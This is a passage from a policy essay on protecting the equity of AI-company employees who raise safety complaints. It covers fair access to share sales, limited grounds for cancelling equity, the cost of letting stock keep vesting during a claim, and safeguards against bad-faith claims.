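A ban on cancelling equity would leave much of the threat in place if the company could still exclude critics from share sales. Equal access to those sales also has to be easy to check. If managers can decide case by case how much each person may sell, a former employee will struggle to prove that a low limit was a punishment, so a published formula that applies to everyone would be safer. The company might object that, to retain current staff, it needs to favour them, as OpenAI did in its December 2024 sale. It could do that without treating critics worse than other former employees.

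Companies also have legitimate reasons to take back pay. Stock exchange rules require listed American companies to recover some executive bonuses if they later have to correct their accounts. A company may want to recover stock from someone who sold its model to a rival. The contract could let the company cancel equity in such cases, but only if a court or an independent arbitrator agreed. Even if an employee's equity were protected, the company could still sue them for damage caused by leaking secrets.

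Letting stock keep vesting during a claim would cost a large developer little. The hypothetical researcher's stock vests at $500,000 a year. Even if 100 such researchers had claims under way at once, the annual cost would be $50 million, less than 1 per cent of the $6 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on stock pay in 2025. A start-up with much less money might find even a few claims expensive.

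Bad-faith claims are a more serious objection. An employee who expected to lose a job for poor work could make a safety complaint and collect another $1 million of stock while the case dragged on. To prevent this, continued vesting could begin only after a judge or official had found reasonable cause to believe the claim, the test SB 53 uses for temporary relief. American mine safety law lets miners return to work during a case unless the government finds the complaint frivolous. An independent holder could also keep the shares until the case ended, so that the company could recover them if the claim proved dishonest. That would protect an honest researcher's stock, but the researcher could not sell any of it during the case to pay for rent or a lawyer.
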